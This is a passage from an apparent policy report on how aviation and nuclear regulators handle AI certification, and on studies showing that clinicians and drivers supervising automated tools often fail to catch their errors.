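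If the network finds the runway in all of 3,000 independent images that were not used to train it, engineers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about one in 1,000. But frames from a single approach are too similar to count as independent, and the result holds only for conditions like those in the images. Aviation's targets are also much stricter. The usual limit for a failure that could destroy an airliner is one in a billion flight hours, and engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that by testing alone. Regulators avoid this problem with conventional software by relying on the traced design instead of a measured failure rate.

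The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to provide "learning assurance" instead. For the runway camera, a developer would define the runways, distances and weather in which the system will operate, and show that its images are representative of them. It would keep the test images separate from the training images and estimate how well the network will perform on new images. It would then freeze the network and check that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one it trained.

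### EASA's levels and its unfinished rules

EASA classifies AI systems by the authority they have. The table follows EASA (2026) and takes the sublevels from Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The runway examples are illustrations.

| Level | Role of the AI | Runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person with information (1A) or a decision (1B) | Highlights the runway, or suggests abandoning the landing |
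| 2 | Acts under human oversight, in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) | Steers the approach while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention, which a person can override (3A) or cannot (3B) | Lands the aircraft by itself |

These levels measure a system's authority, and EASA separately limits how critical the system can be. Developers grade aviation software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept learned components graded A or B. A camera that only shows the pilot the runway would be Level 1, but if pilots depended on it to land in fog, a wrong picture could be as dangerous as a wrong control command. So a company cannot reduce its regulatory burden just by calling a system assistance.

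EASA published its first proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will connect these standards to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 sets of rules that the agency intends to amend, from aircraft design to ground handling. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not responded to them or published the second proposal by September.

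Level 3 is further behind. In June 2026 EASA released draft technical guidance, not a proposed rule, that covers it for the first time, including operations where the human is remote or absent. EASA took comments until 12 August. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's article that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050. If investors believe those dates, they have little reason to fund a civil Level 3 system now, however clear the guidance becomes.

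EASA already accepts applications before the final rules, under special conditions based on its earlier guidance. Developers of Level 1 systems graded C or D can therefore apply now, but the route is provisional, and they cannot be sure that evidence collected now will satisfy the final rules.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA began with individual applications instead of general rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that industry has no method for assuring the safety of AI, and that uncertainty about acceptable methods hinders market adoption. An advisory committee had asked for the roadmap in 2022 to reduce that uncertainty. The roadmap recommends starting with lower-risk uses and with models that stop learning before they enter service.

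The best-documented application is a Collins Aerospace tool that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a slow conventional calculation. Collins chose this function because the pilot makes the decision and a failure would have only minor effects, which put the software at grade D. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results to the FAA, and the two agreed in an "issue paper" on how to prove that the network meets the rules.

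An issue paper sets the method for one project and, unlike a De Novo decision, does not create a route that competitors can use. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, want regulators to publish more detailed papers on common uses. They also warn that companies may have to certify twice if the FAA and EASA do not agree on a method. In *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, Ryan (2026) reports that the leaders of the two agencies will regularly review certification routes and flight deck automation.

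The FAA's latest general position is FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025). It sorts automation by task into four categories:

- Assistive automation helps the pilot perform the task.
- Supervised automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it.
- Alternative automation needs no monitoring while it operates, but the pilot can still do the task.
- Autonomous automation leaves the pilot no means of doing it.

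The framework requires more rigour for riskier operations and lets applicants choose which kind of automation to pursue. It offers terms and principles for discussion but sets no tests that a neural network must pass.

### No sign of a first Level 1 certificate

In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager said the agency's framework would allow it to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). EASA does not appear to have issued such a certificate. Its September 2026 account of its AI work describes guidance, research and proposed rules but names no certified system.

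Daedalean's certification dates had already slipped by 2025. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) carried an announcement that the company's joint research with EASA had made the first Level 1 certifications possible. At the time, Daedalean planned to certify traffic detection and landing guidance at grade C in 2023, and emergency landing, with direct control of the aircraft, at grade B in 2024. In a 2025 interview, its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, hoped to certify the first product by the end of that year.

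An industry standard for machine learning is late as well. A joint European and American committee had planned to publish it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December. The first edition will cover only grades C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

The FAA has a precedent for machine learning in a safety system. The latest collision avoidance standards, called ACAS X, use risk models that engineers developed with machine learning, while older versions relied on rules for particular scenarios. The resulting logic is a set of precomputed tables, which engineers can inspect more directly than a neural network that interprets camera images, so the precedent is of limited help to Daedalean.

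### Daedalean's sale to a drone maker

In August 2025 Destinus, a European drone company, agreed to buy Daedalean for about $225 million, and completed the purchase in December. Destinus planned military uses for the technology, including target seekers for missiles, navigation without satellite signals and coordination of drone swarms (ASDNews, 2025). Gouverneur became Chief Military Program Officer. Destinus said that Daedalean's civil work would continue.

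Daedalean offers the best evidence for displacement among the companies considered here. Its engineers had worked on civil certification for years, and its new owner, Destinus, wanted to use their work in weapons. But neither company gave slow certification as the reason for the sale. AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reports that Destinus cited regulatory, technical and operational constraints for a different decision, its retreat from a hypersonic airliner.

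In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), Gouverneur says that both regulators had given the company the guidance it needed, which suggests that unclear rules were not the problem. He also describes "non-certified military markets" as "excellent proving grounds" whose lessons feed back into the certified products. But a chief executive has reason to sound optimistic about certification during a sale, so his statements do not settle the matter. Years of missed dates could still have left Daedalean short of money, like the firm with two years of cash in the earlier numerical example.

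Demand from the war in Ukraine would explain the sale even if regulation had played no part. Warwick notes in *Uncrewed Startup Destinus To Buy AI Avionics Developer Daedalean* that Ukraine was already using a Destinus cruise missile. A company whose cameras can navigate where an enemy jams satellite signals would have found military buyers even if EASA had certified its products on time.

### Merlin and Reliable Robotics

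Merlin, a Boston company, is developing a system that flies an aircraft from take-off to landing and talks to air traffic control. It chose to certify the system first in New Zealand, on a Cessna Caravan, a small cargo aircraft. Weston (2022), describing Merlin's experience at a seminar there, complained that certification plans often stalled while companies waited for special conditions and exemptions. This is uncertainty about the route to certification. The FAA was still involved in Merlin's case, since it jointly approved the list of requirements in 2021.

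Meanwhile, Merlin took on military work that gives it more flexibility. *Civil & Military Certification Programs* (Trank, 2024), a presentation by Merlin's certification manager, explains that the US military can accept a design that does not comply with its standards if it judges the risk tolerable. One military procedure does not require an agreed list of standards. Merlin has a contract worth up to $105 million to adapt its system for C-130J transport aircraft.

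Merlin once said it was building a "non-human pilot" and later called itself a developer "for defense customers". Its revenue reflects the same shift, with nearly all of the $2.2 million it earned in the second quarter of 2026 coming from the US government, according to AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026). But the company spent $27.3 million that quarter, so investors funded most of its work, and it continued the civil programme.

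Certification may not be the main cause of Merlin's delays. In October 2024 Trank expected civil approval in the last quarter of 2025, but AIN reports that the company now gives no date for it. Trank also expected C-130J demonstration flights in the third quarter of 2025, after a critical design review that Merlin passed only in June 2026. Both projects ran late, even though the military one had a more flexible approval process, so engineering or funding probably accounts for part of the delay.

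The learned software does not seem to have held up the rest of Merlin's system either. In August 2026 New Zealand's regulator accepted the test evidence for the flight control computer and the communication system together, leaving one stage before final compliance. Merlin also closed an issue paper on the machine learning that handles speech.

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, is automating the same type of aircraft but leaves the radio to an operator on the ground. The FAA accepted its list of requirements in 2022, and the company aims for approval in 2028. In April 2026 it raised $160 million to build what its chief executive called a "mountain of evidence" for the FAA, according to DroneXL (2026). Investors were evidently willing to fund civil certification of a highly automated aircraft.

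Reliable also sells to the military. Goldstein's *Reliable Robotics Signs Purchase Agreement With Air Force* reports a sale for tests on an uncrewed Caravan from mid-2026, and Flying's *Reliable Robotics Earns Military Airworthiness for Remotely Piloted Caravan* describes the military approval that followed. The military work looks more like a source of income and flight experience than a replacement for civil certification. Press accounts describe the system as a continuous autopilot. If it contains no learned model, its progress shows that investors accept a long review, but not that they would accept one whose rules are unsettled.

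Merlin and Reliable have similarly used experimental permission as a step towards certification. New Zealand gave Merlin an experimental certificate in 2025 so that it could begin certification flight tests. In March 2026 the FAA chose Reliable for a programme in which companies test new aircraft. Neither company has given up on certification to keep flying as an experiment.

### Advice on a tablet

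An app on a pilot's tablet needs no design approval because it is not part of the aircraft's certified design. Airlines still need permission to use such apps, and the FAA limits what the apps can do. These apps are aviation's closest equivalent to exempt clinical software.

Many current projects only advise the crew or help staff on the ground. AVweb describes three of the ten finalists in EASA's September 2026 competition: a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options, a tool that analyses safety reports and software that helps engineers with certification. The cockpit aid's maker says "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Airbus's work with the French company Mistral AI is starting with documentation and pilot assistance, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026).

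None of these projects is known to have begun as an autonomous system, so they show what companies build but are not evidence that regulatory uncertainty pushed them away from autonomy. Language models suit documents better than flight controls under any rules. Daedalean showed its landing guidance on a tablet during flight tests, but it intended to certify the system.

### A deliberate order or a missing route

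Regulators intend AI systems with little authority to come first. In Halldale's article, EASA says its framework "deliberately sets boundaries", letting low-risk uses advance faster while limiting how critical an AI system can be. In its roadmap, the FAA recommends the same order so that regulators can learn from experience. Nuclear plants similarly sort their uses of AI by effect on reactor safety. On this reading, a company that builds a cruise-level adviser before an automatic pilot is following the policy rather than evading it, and the adviser still goes through review.

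The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI only ever to assist them, with humans as the sole decision-makers. It warns against giving AI even limited operational authority. Pilots have jobs at stake, but they also object to systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, and engineers describe a similar technical problem.

In the NASA presentation *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, Neogi (2024) supports the other reading, arguing that the lack of assurance methods makes development uneconomic and delays adoption in safety-critical systems. Companies might then take the technology to customers who ask for less evidence. Under this reading, the gap at grades A and B matters most, because a firm with a good automatic landing system cannot get civil approval by offering more tests.

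Both readings can be true, because a regulator may choose a sensible order and still take so long over the first step that companies leave. EASA's policy would look more successful if the agency had certified several assistance systems by now. Because it has not, low-authority products have offered companies no quick way into civil aviation, and regulators have had little chance to gain the experience the policy depends on.

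The new industry standard could help show whether unclear methods have been holding companies back. It should make the expected evidence clearer at grades C and D without making it much cheaper, and leave A and B unchanged. If unclear methods have been the obstacle, applications should rise at C and D in the years after publication. If they do not, the obstacle is more likely to be cost, weak demand or the technology itself. Researchers would also need to compare AI companies with avionics firms that use no learned models, since a general rise in defence spending would draw both towards military work.

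The outcome of Daedalean's own application, filed in December 2021 to certify its traffic detection system, will also be informative. If Destinus completes the certification work, the sale will look like a way of paying for it. If Destinus lets the application lapse after the standard is published, when the route to certification is clearer than ever, military demand probably mattered more than the rules.

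## Nuclear power: AI in work that does not affect reactor safety

EASA or the FAA has to accept a new aircraft system before the manufacturer can install it. The company operating a US nuclear plant decides for itself whether a change needs the NRC's approval, and NRC inspectors can check its reasoning afterwards.

### How plants classify equipment and changes

The strictest quality requirements apply to safety-related equipment. This includes the reactor protection system, which drops control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction in an emergency, and the pumps that cool the core if a pipe breaks.

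Some plants also sort equipment by how much it contributes to overall accident risk, under a rule called 10 CFR 50.69. A safety-related valve that hardly affects that risk then needs less special testing and paperwork. Westinghouse (2025), a reactor maker, advertises savings of $30 million over a plant's life from using data analytics in this sorting.

Under the NRC's newer rules for advanced reactors, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, a plant needs prior approval to move equipment out of the safety-related class, so it can't avoid review just by relabeling equipment.

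Another rule, 10 CFR 50.59, governs changes to the plant and its procedures as its safety analysis report describes them. That report explains the design and how the plant would withstand accidents. According to the eCFR, the operator can make a change without amending its licence if the technical specifications (the operating limits in the licence) stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. A change needs approval if it would do any of the following:

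- make an accident or an equipment malfunction more than minimally more likely, or its consequences more than minimally worse (four criteria)
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result (two criteria)
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from a calculation method that the safety analysis relies on

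### A search assistant and a rod controller

Suppose a plant installs an assistant that finds and summarises technical documents. The assistant doesn't change the equipment or any procedure described in the safety analysis report, so the plant's engineers can end their review without applying the eight criteria. They would have to reconsider if staff began following the assistant's summaries instead of the approved procedures.

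Suppose the plant wants a neural network to move the control rods during normal running. In many pressurised-water reactors a conventional controller can already do this, and it is not safety-related, because a separate protection system shuts the reactor down if it exceeds a limit. The plant would still almost certainly need a licence amendment. The safety analysis covers accidents in which rods withdraw when they shouldn't, and to avoid an amendment the operator would have to show that the network increased the likelihood of these accidents no more than minimally. It would also have to rule out new kinds of malfunction, such as moving rods in a pattern that the old controller could not produce. Such claims about rare failures are hard to support by testing alone, as with Daedalean's runway camera.

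A program that recommends rod movements to a human operator lies somewhere in between. Whether it needs approval could depend on how the safety analysis report describes the operator's task.

AI may also influence these decisions. The September 2025 workshop agenda on the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* page includes a talk by Brad Fox of the start-up Nuclearn on how AI is transforming 50.59 work. A program that drafts these evaluations counts as office software, but if it missed one of the criteria and the engineer didn't notice, a change could go ahead without the review it needed.

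In July 2026 the NRC proposed to let plants make more decisions themselves. American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* explains that operators could use numerical risk results to show that an increase in risk is minimal. They could also change calculation methods without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for validating the methods. This might allow some machine-learning methods. The changes are part of a 553-page rewrite of the licensing rules, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC was still holding public meetings on the proposal in August, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

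### The 2024 gap analysis

The NRC paid the Southwest Research Institute to find out where the agency's rules fit AI badly, and published the result in October 2024. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the researchers began with the NRC's regulatory guides, which set out acceptable ways to meet the regulations and are often more detailed. They asked whether a plant could use AI within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide gave enough help in evaluating the AI. They then checked the regulations for conflicts.

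The researchers screened 517 guides, according to Han, Jeon and Kim (2026), in *International Regulatory Frameworks for AI in Nuclear Power Plants*. They found potential gaps in 71 of them, about one in seven, and sorted these into eight groups:

| Group | The difficulty with AI |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The guides assume that a person acts |
| Special computations | They give too little help in judging a learned model's calculations |
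| Testing before and during start-up | AI may need extra tests, for example of how it fails |
| Habitable control rooms | Without people inside, the aim might shift to protecting equipment |
| Periodic testing and monitoring | The guides assume that people do this work (the largest group) |
| Safety-related software | Existing guides apply but may need additions |
| Radiation safety support | The guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals |
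| Training and human factors | It is unclear what operators should learn and when AI should hand over to them |

Few regulations directly block the use of AI, since most require that a task be done but don't require a human to do it. The regulations are stricter for models of emergency core cooling and of how easily reactor metal fractures. They call for methods based on physics, so a purely learned model would conflict with a clear rule.

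Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who leads this work, said in February 2025 that the regulations were "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence". But he added that it was harder to verify qualities such as explainability, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*. A flexible rule permits an application without specifying what evidence will be enough, so the gap analysis mostly found uncertainty about how to get approval.

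### Principles without detailed guidance

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. EASA's levels measure only an AI system's authority, but the nuclear regulators consider its autonomy together with how serious a failure would be. If AI only advises people and its failure would hardly matter, a plant may have more freedom to use it. If a failure could be serious but people have time to check the output, as when AI helps to design a safety system, the regulators want a robust verification process. If nobody could check in time, as with software that protects the reactor, either the AI has to work or a more reliable system has to contain its failure.

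They also give an example of harm from a system that seems unimportant. AI might recommend less maintenance on the turbine, which is not part of the reactor. The turbine could then shut down unexpectedly more often, forcing the reactor to shut down too and putting extra strain on the safety systems.

The regulators expect an operator using an AI adviser in the control room to work out which existing standards apply and how to manage the remaining risk, which leaves much of the uncertainty with the operator. The document is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance, and approval in one country does not guarantee approval in another.

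Han and colleagues warn that South Korea's AI law defines high-risk AI mainly by field, so even a simple monitoring aid at a nuclear plant could count as high-risk. A plant would then have little regulatory reason to choose a modest tool over an ambitious one, but it might use neither.

At the September 2025 workshop, Dennis (2025) presented nine options for the NRC in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. His group preferred guidance documents, ranging from an internal guide for staff to a universal guide on AI. Its least favoured options included writing new regulations and changing nothing. Dennis also warned that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. He recommended early meetings between them and noted that the NRC could draw on its earlier evaluations of machine learning.

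The NRC has continued this work without settling the question. Its March 2026 symposium discussed a draft report on evaluating AI that monitors the condition of equipment. In April an international project reported on its first exercise, a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). In November 2026 the NRC still described the existing framework as "generally sufficient" on its website, which now calls AI "super intelligence" or "SI", and treated guidance on particular applications as future work.

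### What plants have deployed

Exelon, then the largest US nuclear operator, told an NRC workshop in August 2021 about automating its corrective action programme, in which staff report problems and managers decide what to fix. ScottMadden, the consultancy that published *AI in Nuclear Operations*, has since tracked more than 60 AI deployments at over ten US operators. About 60% are in active use but have no measured benefit. Core design has the strongest evidence of lasting value, and image analysis has shortened weld inspections.

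In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) announced that its Diablo Canyon plant in California had installed the first generative AI system at a US nuclear plant. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reports that the system, built by the start-up Atomic Canyon, at first searched only public regulatory documents. PG&E estimated that staff spent 15,000 hours a year searching for information, about the working time of seven full-time employees. The company briefed the NRC voluntarily. The state's independent safety committee for the plant learned of the project from the press, but had no safety concerns after two visits.

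In August 2026 Atomic Canyon offered a similar assistant, called NIVA, to the whole US fleet. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), industry bodies had chosen the company through a competition, so customers were asking for the product. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) describes plans for a module that helps staff troubleshoot degraded equipment, which would bring the assistant closer to decisions about the plant.

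Blue Wave AI Labs has published the clearest financial estimates. Its tools predict reactor core behavior and identify faulty sensors, and operators later confirmed some of the sensor predictions. The company estimates that it has saved Constellation, which took over Exelon's plants, more than $1.6 million a year per reactor, according to *Nuclear Engineering International*. The Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* projects lower savings of nearly $80 million over three years at 32 reactors, or about $0.8 million a year per reactor. Gradual installation might explain part of the difference.

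No US plant appears to use AI to perform a safety function. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes *IEEE Spectrum*, which found that most of the 94 US reactors had adopted AI but that the main nuclear language models "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Even PRO-AID, an Argonne National Laboratory tool that diagnoses equipment faults, had not reached a commercial plant by April 2025, according to Slashdot.

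### Why paperwork came first

Some people in the industry want to use AI for safety work but find the regulatory process unclear. Lamb, in *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, records that companies asked the NRC for a "sandbox", a supervised setting where they could work out together how to handle AI in safety-related equipment. *Past, Present, and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* found concern in an industry survey about regulatory uncertainty, as well as about explainability and workforce skills.

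But safety-grade software would still be expensive even with clear guidance. AI runs on digital equipment, so it must also meet the requirements for digital control systems, according to *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria*. Those requirements are demanding even for conventional software. The NRC approved a digital protection system for the Oconee plant in South Carolina in 2010, yet most US reactors still have analogue ones. If plants have been slow to replace analogue protection with conventional software, doubts about AI guidance can't be the main reason they haven't used neural networks.

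AI also has little to improve in a protection system, which mostly compares measurements with fixed limits. The three regulators advise using the simplest suitable technology. Uncertainty probably matters more for tools that monitor safety equipment or advise the people who run it, because these could be useful and nobody has settled what evidence they need.

Plants, by contrast, have an immediate reason to buy AI for paperwork. Brad Fox, whose company sells software for this work, said in Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear* that early designers imagined plants with 300 or 400 staff, while many now employ 700 to 800 or more per reactor. He blamed documentation and compliance for the excess. The savings from search alone look smaller. At an assumed $100 an hour, searching costs Diablo Canyon $1.5 million a year, or $750,000 for each of its two reactors. Even eliminating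 it would save less than half of what Blue Wave claims for its core and sensor tools. Search tools may have spread faster because they are easier to install and their mistakes usually do less harm.

Caution also helps explain the choice of document search. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, told The Markup there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running a nuclear plant "right now". PG&E's Maureen Zawalick called the software a "copilot" and ruled out using it to make decisions. Both had reason to reassure the public, but their plans matched what they said. Neither company is known to have abandoned a safety application, so their choice is not evidence that regulatory uncertainty pushed AI away from safety work.

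### Reactors that would need fewer people

Developers of small advanced reactors have a stronger commercial reason to automate, because a small reactor earns too little to pay a large staff. 404 Media reports that Rian Bahran, a US Department of Energy official, presented a vision of AI-run plants to an international symposium and estimated that people would intervene in less than 5% of normal operations. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the claims "quite concerning". The Energy Department can authorise some test reactors itself, so developers could gain experience with automation on those reactors before applying to the NRC.

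At a 2026 NRC conference, the chief engineer of Westinghouse's eVinci microreactor gave a talk titled "How Human-in-the-Loop Enables Faster Deployment", according to NRC's *Me, Myself, and AI*. The title is the closest any of these companies comes to describing human supervision as a quicker route to market. But a human operator could save time on engineering as well as licensing. Existing plants must also have a minimum number of licensed operators, and a company that keeps people in charge because of that rule is responding to a clear requirement rather than to regulatory uncertainty.

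Researchers could use the change rule to test the effect of uncertainty. In 2018 the NRC clarified how 50.59 applies to digital upgrades of less critical equipment, but kept the evaluation requirement. At least every two years, plants must send the NRC summaries of the changes they evaluate, so researchers could count digital upgrades before and after 2018. If the number rose sharply, clearer guidance on AI might similarly increase the use of AI monitoring tools. The count would not include document-search assistants, because plants don't have to evaluate them under the eight criteria.

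## Whether human supervision replaces the missing review

The exemption for clinical software, the Level 2 category for cars and the lighter evidence that aviation regulators accept for cockpit advisers all rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. If people do catch them, turning an automatic product into a supervised one makes it somewhat less convenient and harms few people. If they don't, the product keeps much of its risk and avoids the review that might have found it.

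The assumption that human supervision can replace review is plainest in US law on medicine, where the exemption requires that a professional be able to check the basis for a recommendation. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, so that clinicians can question, override or suspend a high-risk system, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. But the EU requires oversight in addition to an assessment before sale, while the US exemption accepts it as a substitute for one.

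A person can only do the work of a prior review under certain conditions:

- Time. A nurse who has to act on a sepsis alert within minutes can't reread the patient's whole record.
- Information. The supervisor needs evidence that doesn't come from the tool, such as the scan itself.
- Skill. The supervisor must be able to find the right answer when the tool gives a wrong one.
- Authority. A recruiter who has to justify every override to a manager will make few of them.
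- Independence. The supervisor must not agree with the tool so readily that bad advice gets through, which is the problem of automation bias.

The FDA's guidance considers time and automation bias, but *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, notes that the agency cites only one article, from 2004, to support its concern about bias. Much better evidence on automation bias now exists.

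### How many errors a reviewer removes

Suppose a tool errs in 5% of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 2% of its correct answers. The reviewer fixes 20 of the tool's 50 errors but overrides 19 of its 950 correct answers, leaving 49 errors, compared with 50 without review.

The same reviewer would do much more good with a worse tool, and harm with a better one:

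| Tool's error rate | Errors with no reviewer | Errors missed | New errors | Total with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 16 | 136 |

If a tool errs at rate p, and the reviewer catches a share c of its errors but wrongly overrides a share w of its correct answers, review reduces errors only when p·c is greater than (1 − p)·w. With c at 40% and w at 2%, the tool has to err in more than about 4.8% of cases for review to help. This reviewer is therefore most useful with a tool that a regulator might well have refused, and even then misses 60% of the tool's errors.

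The calculation counts every error equally. If the 20 errors that the reviewer catches would be fatal, and the 19 new errors each lead only to an unnecessary blood test, supervision is clearly worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that reviewers stay as alert when tools improve, which is probably optimistic.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

Researchers have measured how clinicians respond to wrong advice, mostly in simulations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one of the largest effects, from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8%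 when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Those figures show that experience reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. They can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in practice, because the researchers chose the error rate and did not use a real AI product. A doctor who agreed with a wrong suggestion might also have made the same mistake without it, since a case that is hard for the software may be hard for the doctor too.

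In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. The AI generated suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in some. When the AI was wrong, doctors made the same mistake 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not. This 17-point difference could be due to chance. Overall, the doctors listed a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. The comparison favours the AI somewhat, because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. The study's affiliations also include the tool's maker.

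*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tests the assumption behind the FDA's exemption more directly, because its software showed doctors the sources for its answers. In the study, 46 physicians, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, answered exam-style questions, then saw the software's answers and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

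When the software was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases. Physicians did so in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the software's citations supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that came with plausible sources may also have been the more tempting ones. Still, the result casts some doubt on a rule that treats showing the basis for a recommendation as a safeguard.

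According to the published counts, the software was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the software was wrong (34%), but with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right (10%). Their supervision therefore raised the number of errors from 92 to 128. At those rates, the software would have had to be wrong in more than about 24% of cases for the physicians' checking to reduce the total.

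Exam questions suit language models unusually well and leave out information that a doctor would get from a real patient, but trials with fuller cases have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of physicians working with AI models. In two of them, physicians did better with the model than with ordinary reference sources, but physicians using the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in any of the three.

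Whether supervision works therefore depends on the comparison. A supervised tool often does well compared with an unaided doctor. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that correct feedback raised the accuracy of people reading X-rays by 13.4 points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. At those rates, the AI would have to be wrong about three times in four before it lowered the whole group's accuracy on balance. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* found a gain of 42.6 points among emergency specialists looking for subtle cases of collapsed lung. Patients would lose these benefits if a regulator kept all such tools off the market.

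But an exemption rests on a different claim, that the professional removes enough of the tool's errors that nobody needs to test it first. The evidence for that is much weaker. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%. The AI's advice led them to change their answer in 67 of 560 assessments. Of these changes, 38 were from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right, so the advice introduced more errors than it corrected, though the new errors affected only 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed.

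Training does not seem to be enough either. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received some erroneous advice with others who received error-free advice, and let both groups decide when to consult the model. The newsletter AI-Rx, in what appears to be an account of this trial, reports a score of 84.9% for the control group and one 14 points lower for the group given flawed advice. Because both groups had AI, the gap measures how much its errors lowered scores, and it means that trained physicians failed to catch many of them. The newsletter wrongly attributes the gap to AI use itself.

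### Drivers who are supposed to watch

Drivers of Level 2 cars know how to drive and can take over whenever they like, but they struggle to pay attention to a car that rarely makes a mistake. For *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, lent cars to 20 people for four weeks. Ten had a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. By the end of the month, those drivers were more than twice as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, but the direction of the change matters because a test of first-time users would not have detected it.

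People supervising an automated car may fail to intervene even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable car on a test track for about half an hour, until it met an obstacle that it would not avoid. Twenty-one of them hit the obstacle while looking at it, apparently because they had come to expect the car to avoid it. A carmaker that monitors only drivers' eyes would have rated them as attentive.

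Real crashes show similar failures. In April 2024, NHTSA finished an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency could not count the crashes that attentive drivers prevented, so the 211 crashes are evidence that supervision fails, but they can't be used to calculate how often.

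Warnings change how drivers behave. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people who had never used Autopilot drove a Tesla for a month and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention over about 12,000 miles. They learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but some went on doing other things between warnings. The institute also rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems that year. It rated 11 poor and one acceptable, so carmakers could have improved supervision a lot without changing how their cars drove.

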